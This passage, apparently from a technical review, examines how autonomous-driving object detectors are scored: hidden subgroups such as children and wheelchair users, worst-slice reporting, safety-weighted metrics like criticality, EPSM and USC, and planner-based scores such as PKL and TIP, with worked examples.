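CenterPoint may detect many children despite its AP of 0.1 for them, because the benchmark counts a child labelled as an adult as a missed child. MMLF uses a camera-based detector to correct the labels on CenterPoint's boxes, without adding any boxes. When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with the true objects in each image, the mAP on rare classes rose to 73.6. CenterPoint must therefore have located roughly three-quarters of the rare objects, though perhaps with very low confidence, and its main problem was classifying them. Labelling a child as an adult is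 much less dangerous than missing the child if the planner treats both alike, but a planner that allows for children running into the road needs the right label. CenterPoint's recall for all pedestrians combined is 95.5%, but most of them are adults, so this figure is little help in estimating how many children it detects.

A shortage of training examples partly explains the low scores. CenterPoint scores 30.2 on the rare classes in Argoverse 2, a driving dataset that has more examples of its rare classes. But *Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports poor results for wheelchairs, strollers and dogs "despite significant amounts of training data". Small objects return few laser points, and Ma and colleagues note that even people struggle to find a stroller in lidar data.

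### Subgroups that share a label

The standard nuScenes score groups children and adults in one class, so it can't show a difference in performance between them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a class contains subgroups that the labels don't distinguish, and a model may do much worse on one of them.

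One example is a network that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that it gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The overall AUC therefore mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

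Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, looked for subgroups among pedestrians. Two annotators added age and gender labels to images from four driving datasets, one of which already had labels for skin tone. Li and colleagues then ran eight pretrained detectors and counted a pedestrian as found if the predicted box had an IoU above 0.5 with the true one. Averaged over the detectors, the miss rates were:

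| Group | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% | 30.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% | 29.7% |

The detection gap between children and adults is by far the largest, and *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported worse detection of children. The gaps by skin tone are small, and where they were statistically significant, the detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians more often. Lighting matters more than gender or skin tone, although some of the day and night images come from different datasets, so differences in cities and cameras may explain part of the gap between day and night.

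The data closely resemble the wheelchair example. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best detectors, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. Because there were so few children, its overall miss rate was 5.9%, less than one percentage point above its rate for adults.

Li and colleagues suggest that children may be harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. If so, a higher-resolution camera might help more than extra training images of children, but the car has to stop for the child whatever the cause. The miss rates are a poor guide to how real vehicles perform, because these are research detectors working on single camera images, and their miss rates for adults range from 5% to 45%.

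### Objects with no label

The makers of many datasets chose their labels before electric scooters arrived. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a detector trained on such data will generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. The planner may then expect the rider to move at walking speed.

A benchmark can penalise a detector for finding an unlabelled object. If strollers are not labelled and a detector reports one as a bicycle, the box matches no labelled object and usually counts as a false alarm. A detector that did not report strollers would score higher, even though the misclassified box would be more useful to a planner.

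*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) is one of several recent datasets that add missing labels. Annotators spent eight months inspecting 423,798 images from eleven existing driving datasets for 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, animals and warning triangles. Thirty of the classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images. Earlier collections of unusual road objects, such as CODA, contain preselected images, so rare objects are often about ten times as common in them as in SearchAD. A miss rate measured on such a collection is therefore a poor guide to how often a car would miss something on an ordinary drive. Embacher and colleagues also warn that preselection can leave out the objects that are hardest to spot.

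Researchers can also stage scenes to get examples. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers and labelled nine categories, including people pushing an empty wheelchair. But each new label can still contain subgroups that it doesn't distinguish. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle Applications*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) note that existing datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, although wheelchairs differ in frame, propulsion and appearance. They collected 467 images to test whether networks can tell the types apart, and performance dropped when they strongly blurred the images.

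*Dash2Sim* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of road works, lists rare road layouts, behaviour and weather as well as rare objects. Road works often combine several of these. For example, traffic cones may close a lane that is open on the map while a worker directs cars with a hand-held sign. Even if a detector found every cone and worker, its score wouldn't show whether the car can determine which way to go. *Dash2Sim* also notes that rare events become steadily more expensive to collect, because each extra hour of driving consists mostly of common situations.

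### Finding weak slices

The easiest method is to sort the test data by metadata, such as the time, place and weather of each recording. It can find only weaknesses that correlate with the recorded metadata, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images, observes that important failures often don't. The chest X-ray dataset had no label for drains. A radiologist found the problem by reviewing the network's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the rest of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, which made it possible to compare cases with and without drains. This kind of review can reveal unexpected weaknesses, but a reviewer may overlook a pattern that occurs only a few times.

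Clustering automates part of the search. An algorithm groups images that look similar in the network's internal representation, and a person then inspects the groups with high error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on three known subgroups. It worked well for the chest X-rays, where 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. For two subgroups of limb X-rays, the shares in the high-error and low-error groups differed by only three and four percentage points, which a reviewer would probably not have noticed. Three attempts are too few to establish a general success rate, and finding unknown subgroups may be harder. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a reason why clustering can fail. Training tends to make a network discard details that seem irrelevant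 to its task, so the representation being clustered may lack the property that defines a weak slice.

Engineers can also search images by description. For a query such as "wheelchair", a model trained on pictures and text ranks all the images by how well they match. Embacher and colleagues tested this on their hand-labelled images using average precision, which measures how near the top of the ranking the relevant images are. The best model had a mean average precision of 14.3% over the 90 classes, and only 5.65% for wheelchairs. Searches for conditions that fill the whole picture can work much better. One model reached 87% for fog, but the model with the best overall result reached only 1.6%, possibly because it confused fog with dirty windscreens.

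Language search requires engineers to know what to look for, so it can't reveal a slice that nobody has thought of. It may also return the clearest examples first. If the wheelchairs that the search model misses are small, dark or partly hidden, the detector probably detects them less reliably too, and its recall on the search results will be higher than its recall on all the wheelchairs in the data.

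### Reporting the worst slice

A developer can report the lowest recall of any slice of the test data alongside the overall figure. Developers who look only at the average can miss improvements as well as failures. *M4World* (2026) describes synthetic video clips that improved a detector's recall on trucks carrying trees, while the detector's score on the regular test set stayed about the same.

The worst of many slices will look bad even if nothing is wrong. If true recall is 95% in each of 100 slices of 50 objects, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 86% by chance. The same problem affects significance tests. Li and colleagues compare groups by age, gender and skin tone for eight detectors, first on all images and then separately for two lighting conditions, three contrast levels and two kinds of weather. At their threshold of 0.05, about ten of these 192 tests would be significant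 even if no group were harder to detect than another. The age gap is too consistent to be an accident, since it was significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The gender gap at night is less certain. It was significant for six of the eight detectors, but all eight were tested on the same people, so their results aren't independent.

Small slices also have wide margins of error. A detector that finds 25 of 50 wheelchair users could have a true recall anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Li and colleagues report that three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rain. But the average gap was 21.6 percentage points in rain and 21.3 in other weather, so it hadn't shrunk. The children's miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests those images contained only 20 children. Li and colleagues checked their main result by randomly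 removing up to 80% of the adults, and the age gap remained. That check rules out an effect of the large number of adults, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by the small number of children.

The worst-performing slice in a report is only the worst of those that someone labelled. Li and colleagues chose age, gender and skin tone partly because annotators can recognise them in pictures, and left out disability because annotators usually can't recognise it reliably. They also labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. Children may have the worst results only because nobody could score wheelchair users or people stepping out from behind parked cars.

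### From a weak slice to a requirement

A rare object may be easy to detect, and one that is hard to detect may be harmless. In the limb X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the network recognised them well, with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% but was harder to recognise, with an AUC of 0.76. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider errors in recognising it unlikely to matter to patients. On the road, a deer statue in a garden is rare and easy to mistake for a real deer, but a car can safely drive past it.

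*nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of unusual driving situations, selects video clips using a language model's rating, from 1 to 10, of the driving response each clip requires. An unusual object isn't enough for a high rating. Clips score 3 or 4 if they show something worth noticing that doesn't affect the driving, and 5 or higher if they call for a meaningful response. This filter is sensible, but it doesn't estimate how often a detection error would lead to harm. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) comes closer by testing how planners react to paired real scenes.

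A hazard argument must cover how errors on the slice could hurt someone, and how often. The update lowers overall recall by 0.225 points, but how much it raises the risk depends on how the misses of wheelchair users are distributed over time. If the vehicle had to decide from a single image, and every miss were equally dangerous, total risk would rise by only 4.5%, because 522.5 pedestrians out of 10,000 would go undetected instead of 500. If the vehicle instead used the rule from Pai's sign detector, it would confirm a pedestrian after six detections in twelve images. Assuming the images are independent, a pedestrian with a 5% miss rate would stay unconfirmed about once in 2 million encounters, but one with a 50% miss rate would stay unconfirmed 39% of the time. The update would then make unconfirmed pedestrians almost 4,000 times as common, and nearly all of them would be wheelchair users.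 Real images aren't independent, so the increase probably lies between these two figures.

The single-image case also shows that a limit on total risk may not protect a small group. Each wheelchair user would be ten times as likely as other pedestrians to go undetected, yet total risk would barely change. A developer who considers this unacceptable needs a separate limit for the group. A fairness requirement that limits only the gap between groups wouldn't be enough, because a detector that missed half the pedestrians in each group would meet it.

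In Gauerhof and colleagues' pedestrian-crossing example, the car must stop for anyone who is crossing, so they require data that cover a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, including different ages, sizes, gaits and poses, at different distances and degrees of concealment. They don't say how many examples are sufficient. If safety required a miss rate of at most 1% for wheelchair users, a developer would need about 300 independent encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the system met this limit. If one pedestrian in 200 used a wheelchair, ordinary recordings would have to contain about 60,000 pedestrians to provide those encounters. Staged recordings could provide them much sooner, but the staged encounters would have to be as difficult as real ones.

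## Scores that weigh errors by distance, motion and severity

Slices show which kinds of object a detector misses, but within a slice, a wheelchair user on a distant pavement counts as much as one crossing in front of the car. Several research groups have therefore built scores that estimate each error's danger from the object's position, motion and type. They need only labelled recordings and the detector's output, so they don't depend on a particular planner. Some count only the objects that matter for safety, some give every object a weight, and others penalise boxes that make an object seem farther away than it is.

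### Selecting relevant objects

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a score they first presented in 2020. It uses the safe distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's formal driving model. The calculation predicts the positions of the car and each labelled object over the car's stopping time plus 10%. A miss is safety-critical if the missed object is predicted to come closer than the safe distance. The calculation then multiplies the frame's score by a factor for the worst resulting collision: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

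Before this multiplication, the score is a fairly conventional average of the matched boxes' mean IoU and an accuracy figure, which is 1 minus the ratio of misses plus false alarms to true objects. Other factors lower the score if the boxes of nearby objects are inexact, or if the detector takes more than 0.1 seconds to report an object that has come within the safe distance.

In one KITTI scene, a detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course (Volk and colleagues raised the recorded speeds to create the conflict), and the safety score is 0. They also compared three image detectors on KITTI recordings and simulated roads:

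| Data | Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | YOLOv3 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| KITTI | RRC | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Simulated motorway | YOLOv3 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Simulated motorway | RRC | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Simulated country road | YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
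| Simulated country road | RRC | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN finds more objects than YOLOv3 but has a slightly lower safety score. On the country road, RRC has a recall of only 14% but a safety score of 0.79, which Volk and colleagues class as "very good". They explain that the scene contains just two objects, one too far away to matter. The printed formula gives at most 0.57 at that recall, so the published figures presumably leave out irrelevant misses.

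Safe distances and time to collision work better for vehicles than for pedestrians, who can stop or turn abruptly. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the area a pedestrian could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s. A pedestrian counts as critical if that area overlaps the area the car could reach, or if they are on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance.

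Gamerdinger and colleagues tested this rule on simulated crash scenarios. With 96% precision, it identified only 45% of the pedestrians labelled critical, though RSS identified 28% and time to collision 3%. The comparison probably favours the rule, because no standard definition of a critical object exists and they had to create the labels themselves. One of their two labelling methods also checks which areas a pedestrian could reach. A random forest, a simple machine-learning model, reproduced the labels for all road users with 93% precision and 94% recall, but they chose its decision threshold on the test data.

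*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes similar calculations for vehicles. They define a zone around the car from every state other road users could reach in the worst case, and a detector must find everything inside the zone.

### Weighting each object

A yes-or-no selection treats an object just inside the limit very differently from one just outside it. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, use a gradual weight, which they call criticality. It combines three values between 0 and 1:

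distance value = max(0, 1 − (d / D)²)

path value = max(0, 1 − (r / R)²)

time value = max(0, 1 − (t / T)²)

criticality = 1 − (1 − distance value) × (1 − path value) × (1 − time value)

Here d is the object's current distance, r is the closest it will come if it and the vehicle keep their current velocities, and t is the time until then. The user chooses the limits D, R and T. In one example with limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 seconds, a missed car right beside the vehicle has a criticality of 0.98. A car within 30 m but heading elsewhere has 0.60, and distant cars on paths that stay clear of the vehicle have 0.

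Safety-weighted recall divides the total criticality of the detected objects by that of all true objects. The numerator uses the detector's own estimates of position and speed, so an overestimate can make up for a missed object. If two cars each have a criticality of 0.5, and the detector misses one but estimates the other's criticality at 1, the safety-weighted recall is a perfect 1. A matching precision score, which also weights false alarms by criticality, would reveal the problem by falling to 0.5. Ceccarelli and Montecchi combine the two scores into a critical average precision.

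The weights may also differ too little to correct a ranking. Of the three hypothetical detectors tested earlier on 100 objects, A misses 10 harmless ones, B misses all 10 in the vehicle's path, and C misses one in the path and five elsewhere. If objects in the path have a weight of 0.98 and the others 0.60, and the estimates for detected objects are accurate, the detectors' safety-weighted recalls are 0.91, 0.85 and 0.94. C still ranks first, although A is much safer. A would overtake C only if objects elsewhere had less than about a fifth of the weight of those in the path.

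Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on cars in the nuScenes dataset, using 1,500 combinations of limits. Ranking the detectors by critical average precision (AP) instead of ordinary AP changed their order in 567 combinations when boxes had to match within 0.5 m, and in 1,425 when they had to match within 4 m. Many of these changes involve detectors with nearly equal scores. In one example, the detector with the best ordinary AP leads another by 0.889 to 0.886 but trails it on critical AP by 0.926 to 0.929.

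*EPSM* adds severity and comes from the same University of Tübingen group as the scores of Volk and Gamerdinger. For vehicles, it calculates criticality mainly from the time to collision and from how soon and how closely the two vehicles will pass. A pedestrian within about 5 to 6 m has full criticality. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For pedestrians, the probability of serious injury depends on the car's speed V in km/h and the pedestrian's age A in years:

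P(serious injury) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2.9893 + 0.0013 × V² + 0.0286 × A

A similar formula gives the probability of death. EPSM converts these probabilities into a severity between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the criticality c to get a weight w for each missed object. Detected objects have a weight of 0. The worst miss counts sixteen times and the next worst four times:

object score = 1 − (16 × w₁ + 4 × w₂ + w₃ + …) / (16 × c₁ + 4 × c₂ + c₃ + …)

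In one simulated scene, the detector misses a car approaching an intersection from the left. As the two vehicles converge, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

*EPSM* also scores lane detection, because a car that misjudges its lane may steer towards an object it has missed. The two scores are combined so that the worse one dominates:

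combined score = 1 − {[(1 − object score)⁵ + (1 − lane score)⁵] / 2}^(1/5)

If the object score is 0 and lane detection is perfect, the result is 0.13, while a plain average would be 0.5. A final adjustment lowers the score if the car has misjudged its lane and a missed object is in the lane it detected. The adjustment raises the score slightly if the car has detected its lane correctly and the missed object is in the next lane. In tests on 159 simulated crash scenarios, average recall was 95%, but the average object score was 0.70 and the lowest was 0.02. The detections came from a statistical sensor model, so the results demonstrate how the score behaves but don't evaluate any real detector.

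### Penalising boxes that are too far away

The scores above mostly concern missed objects, but a detection can also be dangerous if its box is in the wrong place. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, propose requiring a predicted box to completely cover the true one as seen from the vehicle, and to be no farther away. The planner should then react at least as safely as it would to the true box.

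Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, call these conditions Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC). In the strict version, a box either meets both conditions or fails. The graded version multiplies two values:

cover = area of the true box that the predicted box covers / area of the true box, both in the camera view

distance ratio = cube root of the product of min(1, true distance / predicted distance) at three points

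USC = cover × distance ratio

The three points are the box's closest point and its outermost visible corners on the left and right, seen from above. (The 2026 paper prints "max" where its explanation, and the 2022 formula, require "min".)

Suppose the rear of a car is 20 m directly ahead, and the detector places a box of the right size 1 m too far away. The box appears 20/21 as wide and as high as the true one, so it covers 91% of the true box's area. The distance ratio is about 0.95, which gives a USC of 0.86. If the box were 1 m too near, USC would be 1, although the centre distance would be the same. Placing the box 1 m too far away lowers USC more at close range, to about 0.75 at 10 m compared with 0.94 at 50 m.

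A detector could get a perfect USC by placing every box directly in front of the vehicle, which would then never move. Liao and colleagues therefore intend USC to complement accuracy scores. They average it over the matched boxes in each class and then over the classes to get mAUSC, which they combine with the nuScenes score:

NDS-USC = (NDS + mAUSC) / 2

The 2026 benchmark compares nine detectors on nuScenes: four camera detectors, four lidar detectors and one that combines the two. The camera detector PGD and BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar in its full version, do well on mAP and NDS but noticeably worse on mAUSC. Camera detectors as a group look better on mAUSC than on IoU, because USC doesn't penalise boxes that are too large or too near.

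NDS and USC can also rank detectors in opposite orders. Liao and colleagues later further trained PGD and another camera detector, PETR, with EC-IoU, an overlap measure that gives more weight to an object's near side. In one pair of these versions, PETR led on NDS by 52.4% to 48.9%, but PGD led on USC by 0.817 to 0.770. NDS-USC correlated more closely with collisions in simulation than mAP or NDS did.

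*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) proposes *planning-aware AP*, which takes the direction of an error into account when matching boxes. A predicted box doesn't match if its nearest surface is more than 0.5 m too far away. The metric leaves out objects hidden behind others and compares boxes by the average distance between their four corners, so the same rotation error produces a larger distance for a long lorry than for a bicycle.

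To test the score, Tanaka and colleagues took the true objects in nuPlan, a driving dataset with a simulator, and shifted some of them by 0.6 m. They then let a planner drive with the shifted objects:

| Objects shifted | Direction | mAP | Planning-aware mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Within 20 m | Nearer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Within 20 m | Farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
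| Beyond 20 m | Nearer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Beyond 20 m | Farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

Within 20 m, the new score distinguishes a harmful shift from a harmless one, while mAP doesn't. But the new score falls just as far when distant objects move away, which hardly affects the driving. The 0.6 m shift is also just over the 0.5 m limit. If the shift were 0.4 m, its direction would not affect the score.

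BEVFusion had a higher mAP than the lidar detector CenterPoint on nuScenes (68.4 against 56.3) but a lower planning-aware mAP (26.0 against 36.9). This agrees with BEVFusion's weak result on USC. Leaving out hidden objects is riskier, because a pedestrian partly hidden behind a parked van may be about to step out, although Tanaka and colleagues argue that hidden objects often have little effect on planning.

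### One missed pedestrian

A car is driving at 36 km/h (10 m/s) when its detector misses a 40-year-old pedestrian standing 20 m ahead. The detector finds the other nine pedestrians, all far from the road, and raises no false alarms. The missed pedestrian is either in the car's lane or on the pavement, 3 m to the side of the car's path.

| Score | In the lane | On the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, AP and planning-aware AP | 0.90 | 0.90 |
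| Volk and colleagues | Frame score multiplied by 0 or 0.5 | Little or no penalty |
| Gamerdinger and colleagues | Critical | Critical |
| Ceccarelli and Montecchi, criticality | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| *EPSM*, object score | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| USC | Not counted | Not counted |

If the car can brake at 6 m/s², Volk's method looks 1.8 seconds ahead. By then the car would be within 2 m of a pedestrian in its lane, so the missed detection is critical. The factor depends on whether the method rates the collision as serious or probably fatal. A pedestrian on the pavement is probably outside the sideways safe distance, but Gamerdinger's method allows for the pedestrian starting to walk. At 2.8 m/s, the pedestrian could reach the car's path in 1.1 seconds, before the car arrives.

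With Ceccarelli and Montecchi's limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 seconds, the pedestrian in the lane has a path value of 1, so the criticality would be 1 whatever the other values were, even if the pedestrian were 50 m away. For the pedestrian on the pavement, the three values are 0.55, 0.98 and 0.94, which combine to give 0.999.

EPSM's formula gives a 46% probability of serious injury. Because this is below 50%, *EPSM* predicts no harm to the pedestrian and sets the severity at 0.37. Nobody else in the scene is critical, so the pedestrian's criticality cancels out and the object score is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. This is "good" on EPSM's scale, with a low risk of damage to the bodywork. At 50 km/h, the score would be 0.36, or "very bad".

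USC applies only to detected objects, so a missed object affects NDS-USC only through NDS, which makes up half of the combined score. A missed pedestrian therefore lowers NDS-USC by half as much as it lowers NDS, though NDS-USC penalizes misplaced boxes more heavily than NDS does.

### From weights to a tolerable rate

Only Volk's method clearly distinguishes the two positions. Whether it should depends on what the pedestrian does next. Assuming constant motion means classing the person on the pavement as harmless, while allowing for every possible movement means classing nearly everyone beside a city street as critical. Choosing between these assumptions requires data on how often pedestrians step into the road.

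Many of the other numbers, and the labels given to scores, are also judgements. EPSM's injury formulas come from accident data, but no comparable evidence supports counting the worst miss sixteen times. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while *EPSM* calls the same range "bad", so YOLOv3's 0.48 on KITTI would change from good to bad with no change in the detector or the score. Developers can check whether a ranking holds under other plausible values, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi did with their 1,500 combinations.

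Relating any of these scores to a safety target is harder. Ceccarelli and Montecchi state that their weights are not probabilities, so a criticality of 0.5 doesn't mean that a miss leads to harm half the time. The scores are also proportions, like recall, so they don't give the number of misses per hour. If a detector has a safety-weighted recall of 0.99 and the car meets 1,000 fully critical objects an hour, it misses about ten of them. On a road with one such object an hour, it misses one every 100 hours. Both rates are far above Oboril and colleagues' limit for motorways.

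To estimate a rate of harm, engineers would have to replace each weight with the probability that the miss injures someone. Injury formulas like EPSM's give only part of that probability, because they assume a collision happens. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) at least uses physical units. It measures how much speed a car loses to false alarms and how hard it would have to brake for objects it missed.

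Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, observe that work on such scores rarely shows that they make planning safer. They used criticality to choose which detections a planner receives, and measured how far its plans differed from plans based on the true objects. On ten nuScenes sequences, discarding detections with low criticality reduced the median difference for one detector from 22.7 to 9.0. Keeping every detection with very high criticality, however low its confidence, raised the median to 27.3 because many of the extra objects did not exist. In one scene, though, a similar rule restored a real bus that the confidence threshold had removed, and the planned path moved closer to the correct one.

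## Scores that compare the planner's decisions

Some researchers score a detector by running a planner on the true objects and again on the detected ones, then measuring how much the two plans differ. Ceccarelli and Montecchi used this comparison to test their criticality weights. Scoring a detector this way avoids having to choose weights for distance, speed or type of object, because an error counts only as much as it affects the planner.

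### Planning KL-divergence

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduced planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Ceccarelli and Montecchi later used. Its planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded car trajectories from nuScenes. The network receives a map and the bounding boxes of all objects over the past two seconds. It divides the ground around the car into 30 cm squares and estimates how likely the car is to be in each square at each quarter-second over the next four seconds.

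The network makes these estimates twice, with P the result for the true objects and Q the result for the detected ones. For each future moment, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much Q differs from P:

KL divergence = sum over all squares of P(square) × ln[P(square) / Q(square)]

PKL adds up the divergences for all the future moments, and a dataset's score is the average over its samples. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse. Suppose there are only two outcomes, stopping behind a stationary car or driving on. Given the true objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the car and the probability falls to 10%, the divergence is 1.76. If it falls to 1%, the divergence is 3.82.

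Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from nuScenes scenes. PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster, while NDS hardly changed. They also found that the Megvii lidar detector's worst PKL result came from a false alarm directly ahead, which made a truck seem to be reversing towards the car, so the planner stopped. In Megvii's best result, the detector reported several pedestrians who didn't exist, but they had little effect on the plan because the car was waiting at a traffic light.

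Philion and colleagues showed online workers two short animations of the same scene with different artificial errors and asked which was more dangerous. Of 730 responses on 75 scenes, 79% agreed with PKL and 21% with NDS. The survey used only scenes on which the two scores disagreed, so 79% is not PKL's overall rate of agreement with people. Philion and colleagues also doubt that every worker understood the task, because some comments described a collision although the animations only showed detection errors. They had to approximate NDS for single clips because it is a score for a whole dataset.

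*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) calculated PKL for every detector submitted to the nuScenes challenge. The PKL and mAP rankings had a correlation of 0.93 across all detectors, but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. The choice between good detectors therefore depends heavily on the score used. Unlike AP, PKL depends on the confidence threshold. Megvii's median PKL was 0.77 with a threshold of 0.3 for cars, 1.35 with no threshold and 2.61 with a threshold of 0.9.

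A good PKL may only mean that the driving was easy. At night, Megvii's mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its median PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30, possibly because there were fewer objects. Megvii's median PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary, so a test set with many red lights would make any detector look better.

### Weighting objects by a planning cost

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that PKL depends on one neural planner, while most real vehicles plan in other ways. They instead use a cost function that many planners could minimise. It adds up penalties for leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, and coming close to other road users. They weight the penalties so that recorded human driving has nearly the lowest total.

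The gradient of this cost shows how much the cost would change if an object moved slightly. Ivanovic and Pavone use it to weight an ordinary error measure:

weighted score = average over all objects of f(gradient) × ordinary error

One choice for f is 1 plus the object's share of the total gradient. In a simulated head-on encounter, they compared two equally inaccurate predictions of the other vehicle's path. The prediction that veered into the car's way had a gradient of 0.90, and the one that veered away had 0.21. The true path had 0.57. They increased the weight only where the gradient exceeded the true path's, which made the first error count a third more than the second. (The paper prints 25%, which is how much less the second counts than the first.)

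For detection, the nuScenes matching distance is divided by 1 plus the object's gradient, so a 2 m limit shrinks to 1 m for an object with a gradient of 1. This rule lowered Megvii's AP for cars, which means some of its less accurate boxes were on cars that mattered to the plan.

A gradient describes the effect of small shifts in an object's position, so it can't measure the effect of a miss, which removes the object. It can also rank moderate shifts in the wrong order. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which the cost is 1 divided by the distance in metres. Placing an object at 0.9 m instead of 1 m changes the cost by 0.11, and placing one at 2.5 m instead of 2 m changes it by 0.10. The gradient method estimates these changes as 0.10 and 0.125, so it ranks the second error as worse.

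### Comparing the planner's reasons

Li and Yang, who work for the self-driving company QCraft, look at how strongly the planner prefers its chosen action. Many planners give each possible action a utility, a number for how desirable it is in the current situation, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Li and Yang's score, known as TIP, starts with the action that is best given the true objects and calculates its advantage over each alternative:

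advantage = expected utility of the best action − expected utility of the alternative

TIP is the largest fall in this advantage when the detected objects replace the true ones. It is negative if any advantage falls and 0 otherwise.

In one of their examples, a cone stands near the edge of a 6 m road. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 if it doesn't, while braking hard always has a utility of −5. The car would clear the cone at its true position, so driving on has an advantage of 5 over braking. If the detector places the cone in the car's path, the advantage becomes −5, so TIP is −10. Placing the cone near the opposite edge would be a bigger position error, but TIP would be 0 because the car would still clear it.

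Li and Yang used TIP to evaluate a lidar detector over 15 rounds of training. NDS generally kept rising, but neither TIP nor PKL improved much after the seventh round. They also asked ten drivers to compare 258 pairs of scenarios with real detection errors. When TIP and NDS differed on which scenario was worse, the drivers' judgments matched TIP 82% of the time. When TIP and PKL differed, they matched TIP 61% of the time, which is a modest lead for such a small panel.

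### Three errors on one street

A car is driving at 14 m/s (50 km/h) towards a van parked beside its lane. The planner can keep its speed, at a cost of 2 divided by the clearance in metres, or slow down, at a cost of 5. The detector places the van either too near or too far away. The car keeps its speed in every case, but the scores differ:

| | Van too near (0.5 m instead of 2 m) | Van too far (2 m instead of 0.5 m) |
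|---|---|---|
| Advantage of keeping speed | Falls from 4 to 1 | Rises from 1 to 4 |
| TIP | −3 | 0 |
| Gradient at the detected position | 8 | 0.5 |
| PKL, if the planner outputs only its choice | 0 | 0 |
| PKL, if the planner gives both options a probability | 0.24 | 0.51 |

(The last row makes each option's probability proportional to e raised to its utility, and covers a single moment.)

Placing the van too far away is more dangerous. The planner assumes 2 m of clearance and might move towards the van to avoid something else. TIP does not penalise this error because the error further favours the action that was already best. The gradient is also low at the detected position, though it would be 8 at the true position. PKL accounts for the lost margin only if the planner's probabilities reflect it.

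This may explain one of Li and Yang's results. When they added two non-existent vehicles, one on each side of a moving car, the car's path hardly changed. PKL was only 0.25, while TIP was −61.7. The two scales aren't comparable, but Li and Yang's planner outputs a single path with some random noise around it, so PKL can measure little except the path.

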